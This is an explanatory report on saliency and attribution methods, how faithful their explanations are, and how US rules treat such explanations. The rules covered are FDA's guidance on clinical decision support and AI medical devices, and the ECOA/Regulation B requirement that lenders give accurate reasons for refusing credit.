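# Saliency explanations in medical regulation and credit decisions: what the rules ask, how reliable the explanations are, and lessons for frontier AI

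## Saliency maps and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

A saliency map, or heat map, is a coloured overlay on an image that marks the parts which contributed most to a computer model's output. Saliency maps come from attribution methods, which score each feature of an input by its contribution to the output. In a medical scan, the features are pixels. In a loan application, they are entries such as income or credit card balance, and the scores are usually presented as a ranked list of factors. Computer scientists published several of the best-known methods between 2013 and 2017, largely to study deep neural networks, whose outputs depend on millions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret directly. The methods have since been used in medicine and lending, where rules sometimes call for an explanation of an automated result and an attribution is easy to produce.

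Suppose a neural network gives a chest X-ray a high score for pneumonia, and the software lays a red patch over the lower part of one lung. A radiologist will naturally infer that the score is high because of something in that area. If the radiologist also sees a faint shadow there, the patch and the shadow seem to confirm each other.

Suppose a lender refuses a loan because its model gives the applicant 604 points and the cut-off is 640. The average applicant gets 680 (all figures are invented). The attribution divides up the 76-point difference between this applicant and the average. It assigns a loss of 50 points to heavy use of existing credit cards, a loss of 32 to a short credit history, and a gain of 6 to a slightly better than average income. The applicant will read this as the cause of the refusal and, reasonably, as advice that the next application may succeed if they pay down the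 cards.

Neither inference follows from the attribution alone. A formula applied to the network produces the red patch, and different formulas produce different patches. The 50 points depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

### How attribution methods work

The oldest of the methods in common use measures how much the score would change if one pixel changed slightly. For a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the weights give this directly. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but close to any particular image its score behaves roughly like a linear function. The slopes of that function form the gradient, with one derivative ∂S/∂I for each pixel, where S is the score for the finding and I is the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, plotted the absolute value of each derivative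 as a map. The computation is very fast because it needs only one backward pass through the network. However, because the map shows absolute values, it does not separate pixels that raise the score from pixels that lower it.

Gradients also fail wherever the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives x no credit, even though x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0.

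Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, for instance an entirely black image. For feature i, with input x and baseline x′, the attribution is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the one-line example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Its average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. Sundararajan and Taly's group tried the method on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs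 of the retina. The attribution fell on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions, and it was positive around the edges and negative inside. They also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point to later counterexamples to the uniqueness claims and offer new sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

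Medical imaging researchers have made heavy use of another method, Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional neural networks. These networks pass small filters over an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM works on these grids instead of on pixels. It computes the gradient of the score y with respect to every cell of feature map Aᵏ, averages those gradients into a single weight αₖ, adds up the weighted feature maps, and keeps only the positive part:

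map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The software then stretches the coarse grid to the size of the image. A toy example illustrates the last step of the formula, using two feature maps of four cells each, weighted 0.5 and −1.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature map (weight 0.5) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second feature map (weight −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
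| Positive part, as displayed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom-right corner counted against the finding exactly as much as the top-left corner counted for it, but the map doesn't show it. Developers usually rescale the map so that its highest value is 1, so the top-left corner appears in full red even though the evidence in this example cancels out. Selvaraju's team dropped the negative part because they wanted to locate the object, and negative regions in a photograph probably belong to some other object. They also proposed a second map, made with the gradients reversed, which in the toy case would light up only the bottom-right corner. A doctor who gets only the first map can't tell that the second would show anything.

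*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) identified a different problem, which the averaging step causes. The weight of 0.5 in the table is an average over four cells. Suppose the gradients were 0 in the top left and bottom right, and 1 in the top right and bottom left. The first feature map is active only in the top left, where the gradient is 0. In a network that feeds its feature maps straight into one final layer, that corner therefore adds nothing to the score, but Grad-CAM still colours it. HiResCAM, the paper's alternative, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the average. Draelos and Carin prove that for networks with a single final layer of this kind, HiResCAM marks only locations that the network used. On some chest CT scans, they found that HiResCAM placed the evidence for a lung abnormality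 in the lungs, while Grad-CAM, applied to the same network and scan, placed it over the heart and body wall.

How much this matters depends on the network. In several popular designs, including the standard ResNet and DenseNet, the final layers already average each feature map, so every cell in a map has the same gradient and the two methods give identical pictures. Neither method has a guarantee for networks outside these groups. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared them on a breast MRI classifier that used a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Grad-CAM was better than HiResCAM at finding the regions whose removal lowered the model's confidence.

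For tables of figures, such as credit files, the best-known approach borrows from the theory of cooperative games. Shapley values divide a group's joint winnings among its members, and here the members are the features. One starts from a base value, the average prediction for somebody about whom the model knows nothing, and then reveals the features one at a time, noting how far each moves the prediction. Since the order can matter, the method averages over all possible orders. For feature i out of n this gives

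φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (f(S and i) − f(S))

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the expected prediction given only those features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named their version SHAP. They showed that, among methods which explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only this one meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so as to rely on it more. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because the number of sets doubles with every extra feature, so software estimates the values. Many of the estimates assume that features vary independently of one another, which income and credit limits, for example, probably do not.

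For a linear model with independent features, SHAP is simple enough to check by hand, because each feature's contribution is its weight times its difference from the average. The invented loan example uses such a model. The model deducts 1 point for each percentage point of card limits in use, adds 4 for each year of credit history, and adds 1.5 for each thousand dollars of income.

| Feature | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Contribution | Average, approved applicants | Contribution |
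|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card limits in use | 80% | 30% | −50 | 20% | −60 |
| Credit history | 3 years | 11 years | −32 | 20 years | −68 |
| Income, thousands of dollars | 52 | 48 | +6 | 55 | −4.5 |

The two sets of contributions are for the same model and the same applicant, and the arithmetic is correct in both. Yet the main reason for the refusal changes from card use, which the applicant could reduce within months, to a short history, which only time will fix. Income also switches between counting for and against the applicant.

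The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of baseline. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline sets both to 0, and the actual inputs are 1 and 3. Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients credits the first input with the entire output, while the Shapley calculation credits each input with half. They concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective", as the credits add up to the output in both.

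*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input by removing words or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model with few terms to those outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

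### Faithfulness, plausibility, stability and usefulness

People may mean different things when they call an explanation good. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a group at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, separates four qualities. Faithfulness, which the paper and some others call fidelity, is how closely an explanation matches what the model used. Plausibility is how closely it matches what a human expert would point to. Stability, which the paper calls consistency, is how little the explanation changes when the input or the model changes in ways that should not matter. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps the person using it do their task better or faster.

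Somebody looking at a single heat map can judge only whether it is plausible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore have to establish faithfulness either by proof or by changing the input and observing how the output changes.

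Draelos and Carin give a small example of a map that is plausible but unfaithful. A network labelled a photograph "potted plant", and the Grad-CAM map made it look as if the network had used only the plant, as anyone would expect. HiResCAM, which for this network provably marks the locations that raised the score, also highlighted other parts of the picture. They also showed 250 pairs of maps to paid online workers. For most types of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be better focused on the object (80% to 13% for sofas), although the other map in each pair was the accurate one.

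Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction. They suggest that this may be the worst case, presumably worse than an explanation so odd that the judge distrusts it. Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems, could make the problem worse, because readers have no reason to look again when a saliency map highlights what they expect.

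The opposite case, a faithful map that looks wrong, arises when a model has learned a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the images by hospital alone therefore predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861 (AUC measures how well a model ranks sick cases above healthy ones; guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1). A network could recognise the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, and heat maps showed that it used details such as the labels marking the patient's left or right side. The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on new images from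 the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

If a pneumonia network relied on the side label, a faithful map would highlight that label. A radiologist would probably take this for a software fault, but the map would be accurately showing a flaw in the model. Zech's team drew their maps for the hospital-recognising network, so the maps do not prove that the pneumonia network used the labels. Their other evidence does suggest that it used some information about which hospital an image came from. When they built training sets in which pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the other, performance rose on images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

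Implausible maps can be the most useful ones to a developer. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, the network reached 90% accuracy on a balanced test set, compared with 82% at test time before the change. This is decent evidence that the maps had faithfully shown the network's reliance on faces and hairstyles.

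This is hard to reconcile with the order of testing that Lago and colleagues recommend, in which a method must pass tests of stability, then plausibility, then faithfulness before anyone spends money on studies with doctors. The FDA group recognizes the problem in principle, and gives the example of a map that highlights patient information in the background of an image. Such a map scores badly on plausibility but may still describe a flawed classifier correctly. A developer who screens for plausibility first therefore risks discarding the maps that would have exposed the flaw.

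A heat map that sits squarely on a tumour doesn't establish that the map marks the pixels the classifier uses, or that the classifier uses the tumour. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammography, therefore measures the two separately. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) show that a map's location can improve without a consistent improvement in faithfulness. They trained a brain-tumour classifier in a way that encouraged its Grad-CAM maps to stay the same when the image was cropped or flipped. The brightest point then fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%, but of three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. The study used a single dataset, from which earlier researchers had predicted the type of tumour using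 non-tumour information, so a map that strays outside the tumour there may well show accurately what the classifier uses.

Stability is easier to test. The FDA group took 150 synthetic mammograms, varied the simulated X-ray dose and rotated the images, then rotated the heat maps back before comparing them. The lesion detector's accuracy held steady, but the maps shifted noticeably. If a slightly different dose can move the red patch without changing the diagnosis, a doctor should hesitate to read much into the patch's position. But a map can be stable without being faithful. For example, a method that coloured the centre of every image would be perfectly stable and would reveal nothing about the model.

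An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have no connection to how the system reached its answers. So if doctors perform better with heat maps in an experiment, that is good evidence that the heat maps help but no evidence that they are faithful.

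Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it misleads. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) supports this view. Heat maps from every medical vision-language model tested (models that handle both scans and text) failed at least one of three checks, while those from ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three. Researchers still don't agree on how to measure the degree of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since researchers can assess it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

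### Readable models and trained boxes

The methods described so far produce post hoc explanations, which are accounts of what a model did, computed after training because the model is not readable on its own. Some models need no such account. The invented loan model is a single formula: 594 points, minus the percentage of card limits in use, plus 4 times the years of history, plus 1.5 times income in thousands. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and an explanation of this kind is faithful because it shows exactly what the model used. The lender must still choose a comparison group before naming a main reason, as the two sets of contributions showed.

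A simple form is not enough either. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no reader can understand a linear model with hundreds or thousands of active features, even if they can inspect every weight. Jacovi and Goldberg add that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism in many language models that assigns weights to the words of the input. Some researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation until others produced evidence against this view.

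A box around a suspected lung nodule can look much like a heat map on the screen, but the box is a prediction that a radiologist can check against the scan. It comes from a model that learned to draw outlines from images in which experts had already outlined the findings. Simonyan's gradient maps came from a network trained only on labels for whole images. When Simonyan and colleagues turned their maps into boxes for a 2013 competition in locating objects, the error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which had learned from outlined objects.

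Overlap with an expert's outline is the right test for a box but not for a heat map. Draelos and Carin argue that if a network recognises trains by the tracks, a correct explanation has to highlight the tracks, and so would score poorly on overlap with the train. The same software can produce both boxes and heat maps. The model in the FDA group's mammography study was a detector trained to find lesions, and the heat maps were a separate computation on top of it. An accurate box also doesn't explain other outputs that appear beside it. A product may outline a nodule correctly and print a cancer risk next to the outline, but the risk figure may depend on something elsewhere in the scan.

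## What United States rules require of medical devices and lenders

United States law treats explanations differently in medicine and lending. Some medical software can avoid regulation as a device if it lets health professionals check the basis of its advice. Anyone who refuses credit must give accurate reasons, whatever software they used. Neither rule covers software that analyses scans, including software that produces heat maps.

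### The exemption for software that doctors can check

FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that advises health professionals, known as clinical decision support. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, lists four criteria. Software must meet all of them, and each depends on what the maker intends the software to do:

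1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
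4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The exclusion of images is broad. Software becomes a device if it enhances a scan, measures something in it or locates a suspected nodule. Even an ordinary photograph counts as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. In one of FDA's examples, the agency does not intend to regulate a program that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis, but it does regulate the program if it also analyses the image to produce those findings. Adding a heat map therefore can't qualify an imaging product for the exemption, however well the map shows the basis of the result.

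The requirement of independent review matters a great deal for software that works from patient records. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state whom the product is for and which inputs it needs. It should also describe, in plain language, the algorithm's general approach, the data behind it and the results of its validation studies. The software should show the doctor relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data. FDA applies these recommendations to simple, complex and proprietary software, but developers may meet the requirement in other ways.

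Most of this information describes the algorithm in general. A doctor could learn from it that the developers tested the algorithm on few patients like the one being examined, but not why the algorithm recommended a biopsy for that patient. FDA also says that doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, and its examples give some idea of what it means.

Three of the examples describe software that passes. One program suggests treatments for kidney failure by matching a patient's record against practice guidelines, and shows the doctor which criteria the patient met. Another ranks approved cancer drugs from a database of clinical studies and identifies the studies that best match the patient. A third compares the daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease with that of similar patients. In each case the doctor can compare the advice with something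 outside the algorithm, such as a guideline or a published study.

The example that most resembles modern machine learning does not pass. Its algorithm, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, reads a patient's record and latest mammogram report and suggests options for follow-up. FDA objects that the product does not adequately disclose which information it takes from the record. It also does not give details about the data, such as whether the developers kept the validation cases separate from the development cases, and the doctor has no way to understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

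A ranked list from an attribution method such as SHAP would be an obvious way to supply those variables. However, FDA gives no test for whether the algorithm relied on the listed variables. It recommends reporting how well the recommendations performed in clinical studies, and notes that some developers may need to test usability, but a product could do well on both with an unfaithful list. It would be hard to show from the statute's wording alone that a sincere but inaccurate explanation fails, because the wording concerns what the maker intends the software to enable. One could still argue that the statute implies a test of faithfulness, because a doctor who sees the wrong variables hasn't reviewed the basis of the recommendation.

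Explanations also don't help if nobody has time to read them. FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, so an alarm for sepsis or stroke remains a device whatever it displays. The agency's reason is automation bias, which includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because no advice appeared. It expects both to get worse under time pressure. For less urgent decisions, FDA assumes that doctors who have the right information will use their own judgement, an assumption that experiments with doctors could test.

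FDA issued this version of the guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing one from 2022, and reissued it on 29 January to remove leftover references to time-critical decisions. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a law firm's comparison of the 2022 and January 2026 texts, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) conclude that FDA now expects less detailed disclosure. The agency accepts a summary of the algorithm's general approach, written for the intended user, and warns against overloading doctors with information. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, since they thought the 2022 demands "virtually impossible to meet". But they also question whether FDA has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety, and they note that it took the unusual step of making these changes without asking for public comment.

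Their comparison also shows that FDA has become more lenient towards software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease counted as a device. FDA still doesn't say that such software qualifies for the exemption, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, it doesn't intend to enforce them for a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It will still regulate a program that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours.

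Such a program must still allow independent review, so explanations now matter for more products than before. A company can avoid FDA review of a risk score partly by explaining the score. If it can't explain the score, it must go through the device rules before selling the product.

### Imaging products and the draft guidance on AI

The device rules focus on whether a product is safe and effective. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance, confirms that the older product need not use AI. The new product must have the same intended use and must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A developer could therefore compare its device with a product that provides no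 explanations.

The main evidence for an imaging product is how well it performs. At a conference in April 2026, Michelle Tarver, who directs FDA's device centre, told developers that their algorithms must learn from data that reflect the intended patients, and that they should validate the algorithms on such patients (MedTech Dive, 2026). Developers can do this without examining how the model works internally. If a classifier finds 90% of cancers in a suitable test population, that result holds even if nobody can explain how it found them. But the result is little evidence that an accompanying heat map is accurate, because the map can be wrong on scans that the classifier gets right.

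The draft guidance, published by FDA on 7 January 2025, covers what developers should submit and how they should manage a product over its whole life. It has parts on data management, the model, performance validation, and the user interface and labelling, with appendices on designing for transparency and evaluating usability. A heat map is part of what the doctor sees, so it would probably come under the interface and usability headings. Usability tests can show that doctors understand the display and can work with it, but not whether the map is faithful, since an unfaithful display can still be useful.

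FDA had not finalised the draft by April 2026. Tarver said then that the agency was reviewing the comments and planned to issue a final version. Finalising it would not make explanations compulsory, because FDA guidance creates no enforceable duties of its own. Developers of imaging products can therefore choose whether to include a heat map.

### Accurate reasons for refusing credit

By contrast, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give specific reasons when they take adverse action. Adverse action includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. Congress added the requirement in 1976. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article for bank compliance staff, quotes the Senate report on the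 requirement's purpose. The senators thought that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate, and that rejected applicants would "learn where and how their credit status is deficient".

Both aims require the lender to give accurate reasons. A false reason may conceal discrimination, and the applicant may spend a year fixing something that did not affect the decision.

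Regulation B implements the Act. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision, and it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons it gives must be specific and must be the principal ones for the decision. A lender can't just tell applicants that they did not meet the required score or its internal standards.

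The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, also publishes an official commentary on it. Under the section on notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. The lender need not give a particular number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

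This amounts to a limited legal requirement of faithfulness. The lender has to name the right factors but does not have to say "how or why" a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. With a traditional scorecard, most applicants can probably work that out themselves, but a machine learning model may use a factor in less obvious ways. Suppose it lowers an applicant's score because their stated income is unusually high for someone with a very short work history. A notice that gives "income" as a reason would be accurate, but the applicant would probably conclude that they earn too little.

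The reasons must also come from the stage of the process that produced the refusal. If an applicant passes the scoring model and a loan officer then turns them down, the lender must give the officer's reasons, even if the model scored the same factors. If the score falls in a grey area and an officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. An attribution that accurately explains the model's score can therefore be the wrong explanation of the decision.

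### Two ways to choose the principal reasons

A refused applicant may fall short on many factors, so the lender needs a way to pick the principal ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for credit scoring systems. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with a group's average and select the factors with the largest shortfalls. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score.

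Suppose that in the invented loan example, where the cut-off was 640, applicants who only just passed had an average score of 641 and the characteristics in the table.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall in points | Average, applicants who just passed | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card limits in use | 80% | 30% | 50 | 62% | 18 |
| Credit history | 3 years | 11 years | 32 | 10 years | 28 |
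| Income, thousands of dollars | 52 | 48 | none (6 ahead) | 46 | none (9 ahead) |

The main reason again changes with the group, from card use to the short credit history, and the commentary allows either answer. In this small example the lender would probably name both factors, so the applicant would lose little. But if a model has 50 factors and the notice has room for four, the choice of group could determine which factors the applicant learns about.

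Either group is a reasonable choice. Comparing the applicant with people who just passed comes closer to showing what would have been enough. The group of all applicants is larger and more stable, and using it means the lender does not have to decide which scores count as "slightly above" the cut-off.

For a simple scorecard like this one, whose factors vary independently, the comparison with all applicants gives the same values as SHAP for that group, except with the opposite sign. The CFPB dates the two methods to 1982, so regulators had accepted a simple form of attribution 35 years before Lundberg and Lee's paper introduced SHAP.

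They are harder to apply to a complex model. In a scorecard, each factor earns its own points, so anybody can calculate the shortfalls. In a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others, so there are no separate points to compare. A lender can use an attribution method to assign points to each factor, but the result then depends on the choice of attribution method as well as on the group.

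The commentary also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either standard method, but it doesn't define how similar they must be. A lender with a complex model also can't easily make the comparison, because there is no agreed way to run the standard methods on that model. The lender might rely instead on the commentary's more general statement that "various methods" will meet the requirements. It would still have to meet the separate requirement that the reasons be accurate, and the commentary doesn't explain how to check this.

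### The parallel duty for credit scores

Lenders often have further duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs credit reports and the scores based on them. If a lender used a credit score in refusing an application, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. It may have to add a fifth if the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit was a key factor. It must also disclose whether it relied on information from outside sources, such as a credit report.

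The key factors explain the credit score, but ECOA requires the lender to explain its decision, and the reasons may differ. A score might be low mainly because of missed payments, while the lender, using its own model, might refuse the application mainly because the loan is large relative to income. The commentary therefore states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA. Saying only that the lender obtained a credit report is not enough either. If the lender refused the loan because the report showed overdue debts, the notice must name the overdue debts.

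According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, the two laws also differ in scope. ECOA applies only to credit but protects businesses as well as consumers. FCRA protects only consumers, in credit and in other decisions such as those about employment and insurance.

### The CFPB's changing advice on AI

The CFPB first addressed AI in these notices in an encouraging 2020 blog post, *Innovation spotlight*. It described the rules as having "built-in flexibility" because lenders need not explain how a factor counted against someone or stick to a standard list of reasons. The CFPB thought this would help lenders whose models rely on unexpected relationships, provided the lenders know the variables and the key reasons.

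With a complex model, however, identifying the key reasons is hard. The post acknowledged this in its questions for further work, which included how accurate explanation methods are for deep learning and how the 1982 methods apply to AI models. The CFPB invited companies to explore such questions through trial programmes, some of which offered legal protection. Consumer Compliance Outlook's 2021 summary of the post for banks repeated the points about flexibility but left out the question about accuracy.

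Two years after the post, the CFPB took a much firmer position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It said lenders must still give specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. A lender may not use an algorithm if doing so means it can't give accurate reasons, and its failure to understand its own methods is no defence. The CFPB also added a notice to the 2020 post calling it an "incomplete description" of the requirements.

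The circular's first endnote addressed attribution methods. It said that post hoc explanations approximate models and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations, which "may not be possible ...". On this view, a lender that uses SHAP to list the four largest contributions also needs evidence that they describe its model correctly to meet its duty. If it can't get that evidence, it should choose a different model.

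The endnote did not explain what evidence would be sufficient. Its description of explanations as approximations fits LIME, since a lender can measure how closely LIME's linear model agrees with the lender's model. It fits SHAP less well, because exact SHAP values add up correctly by design and checking the sum proves little. The doubtful points are the comparison group, the treatment of factors that vary together, and the software's estimates. A lender might validate only the estimates.

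A further CFPB circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), addresses whether lenders that use AI may rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample notices. An appendix to the regulation had already established that ticking the "closest identifiable factor" does not satisfy the rule if none of the listed reasons is the factor that the lender used. The checklist is more likely to lack the right reason when a model draws on unusual data, such as the pattern of payments into and out of a bank account, because it was written with more traditional information in mind.

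The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, among 67 documents it withdrew that day, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the notice, which called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The CFPB does not seem to have changed its reading of the law. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, reports that the notice cited a general policy against issuing guidance and did not question the documents' analysis or conclusions. In a separate article, NCLC (2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

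The withdrawal of Circular 2022-03 probably changes little for the most part, because the circular mostly applied the words of the Act, the regulation and the commentary to algorithms. A lender that gives inaccurate reasons still breaks the rules. Losing the endnote on post hoc methods matters more, because the commentary contains nothing like it. Lenders now have to infer from the general requirement of accuracy that they should validate their explanations.

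### What binds lenders now

The requirement to give accurate reasons also survived a major revision of Regulation B in 2026. The CFPB published the revision on 22 April, and the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives the effective date as 21 July. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the revision removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

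The notice requirements remain. The Federal Reserve's copy of the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, effective 21 July, still includes the section on notifications. The CFPB's own copy from after that date keeps the accuracy requirement and both comparison methods.

Still, the change affects what a notice can achieve. If a model relies on a factor that closely tracks race, though nobody chose it for that reason, the CFPB would not treat any resulting disproportionate harm alone as a violation under the revised regulation. The lender would still have to name the factor to each applicant for whom it was a principal reason, and these notices might be one of the few ways for outsiders to learn that the model uses it. But outsiders would not learn this from the notices if the lender's attribution method overlooked the factor.

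A court could still strike down the revision. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups in Massachusetts sued to overturn it, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). This is a press release from NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second lawsuit against the changes. Rouzer says the dispute concerns three protections against discrimination that the CFPB removed or narrowed, so the lawsuit does not appear to involve the duty to give reasons.

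Federal regulators' common framework for model risk gave banks a further reason to test their models from 2011 until the regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. Model risk is the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the rescinded documents, including the main 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve, and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

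The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains that it excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models. A large bank's machine learning model for credit scoring should therefore fall within it. But Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes a statement from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators involved, that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". An examiner who found that a bank had never tested its explanations would have to rely on Regulation B and argue that the reasons in the notices were inaccurate.

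### Different consequences for the same error

An unfaithful attribution has very different legal consequences in medicine and in lending. Suppose an imaging product detects pneumonia accurately but its heat map often highlights the wrong part of the lung. The map's errors wouldn't affect the performance results that support the product's clearance. FDA could raise the problem during its review, but the maker could solve it by removing the map. Now suppose a lender's model predicts defaults accurately but its attribution method often picks the wrong factors. Every notice that gives a wrong principal reason breaches Regulation B, even if the lender was right to refuse the loan, and the lender can't fix this by omitting the reasons.

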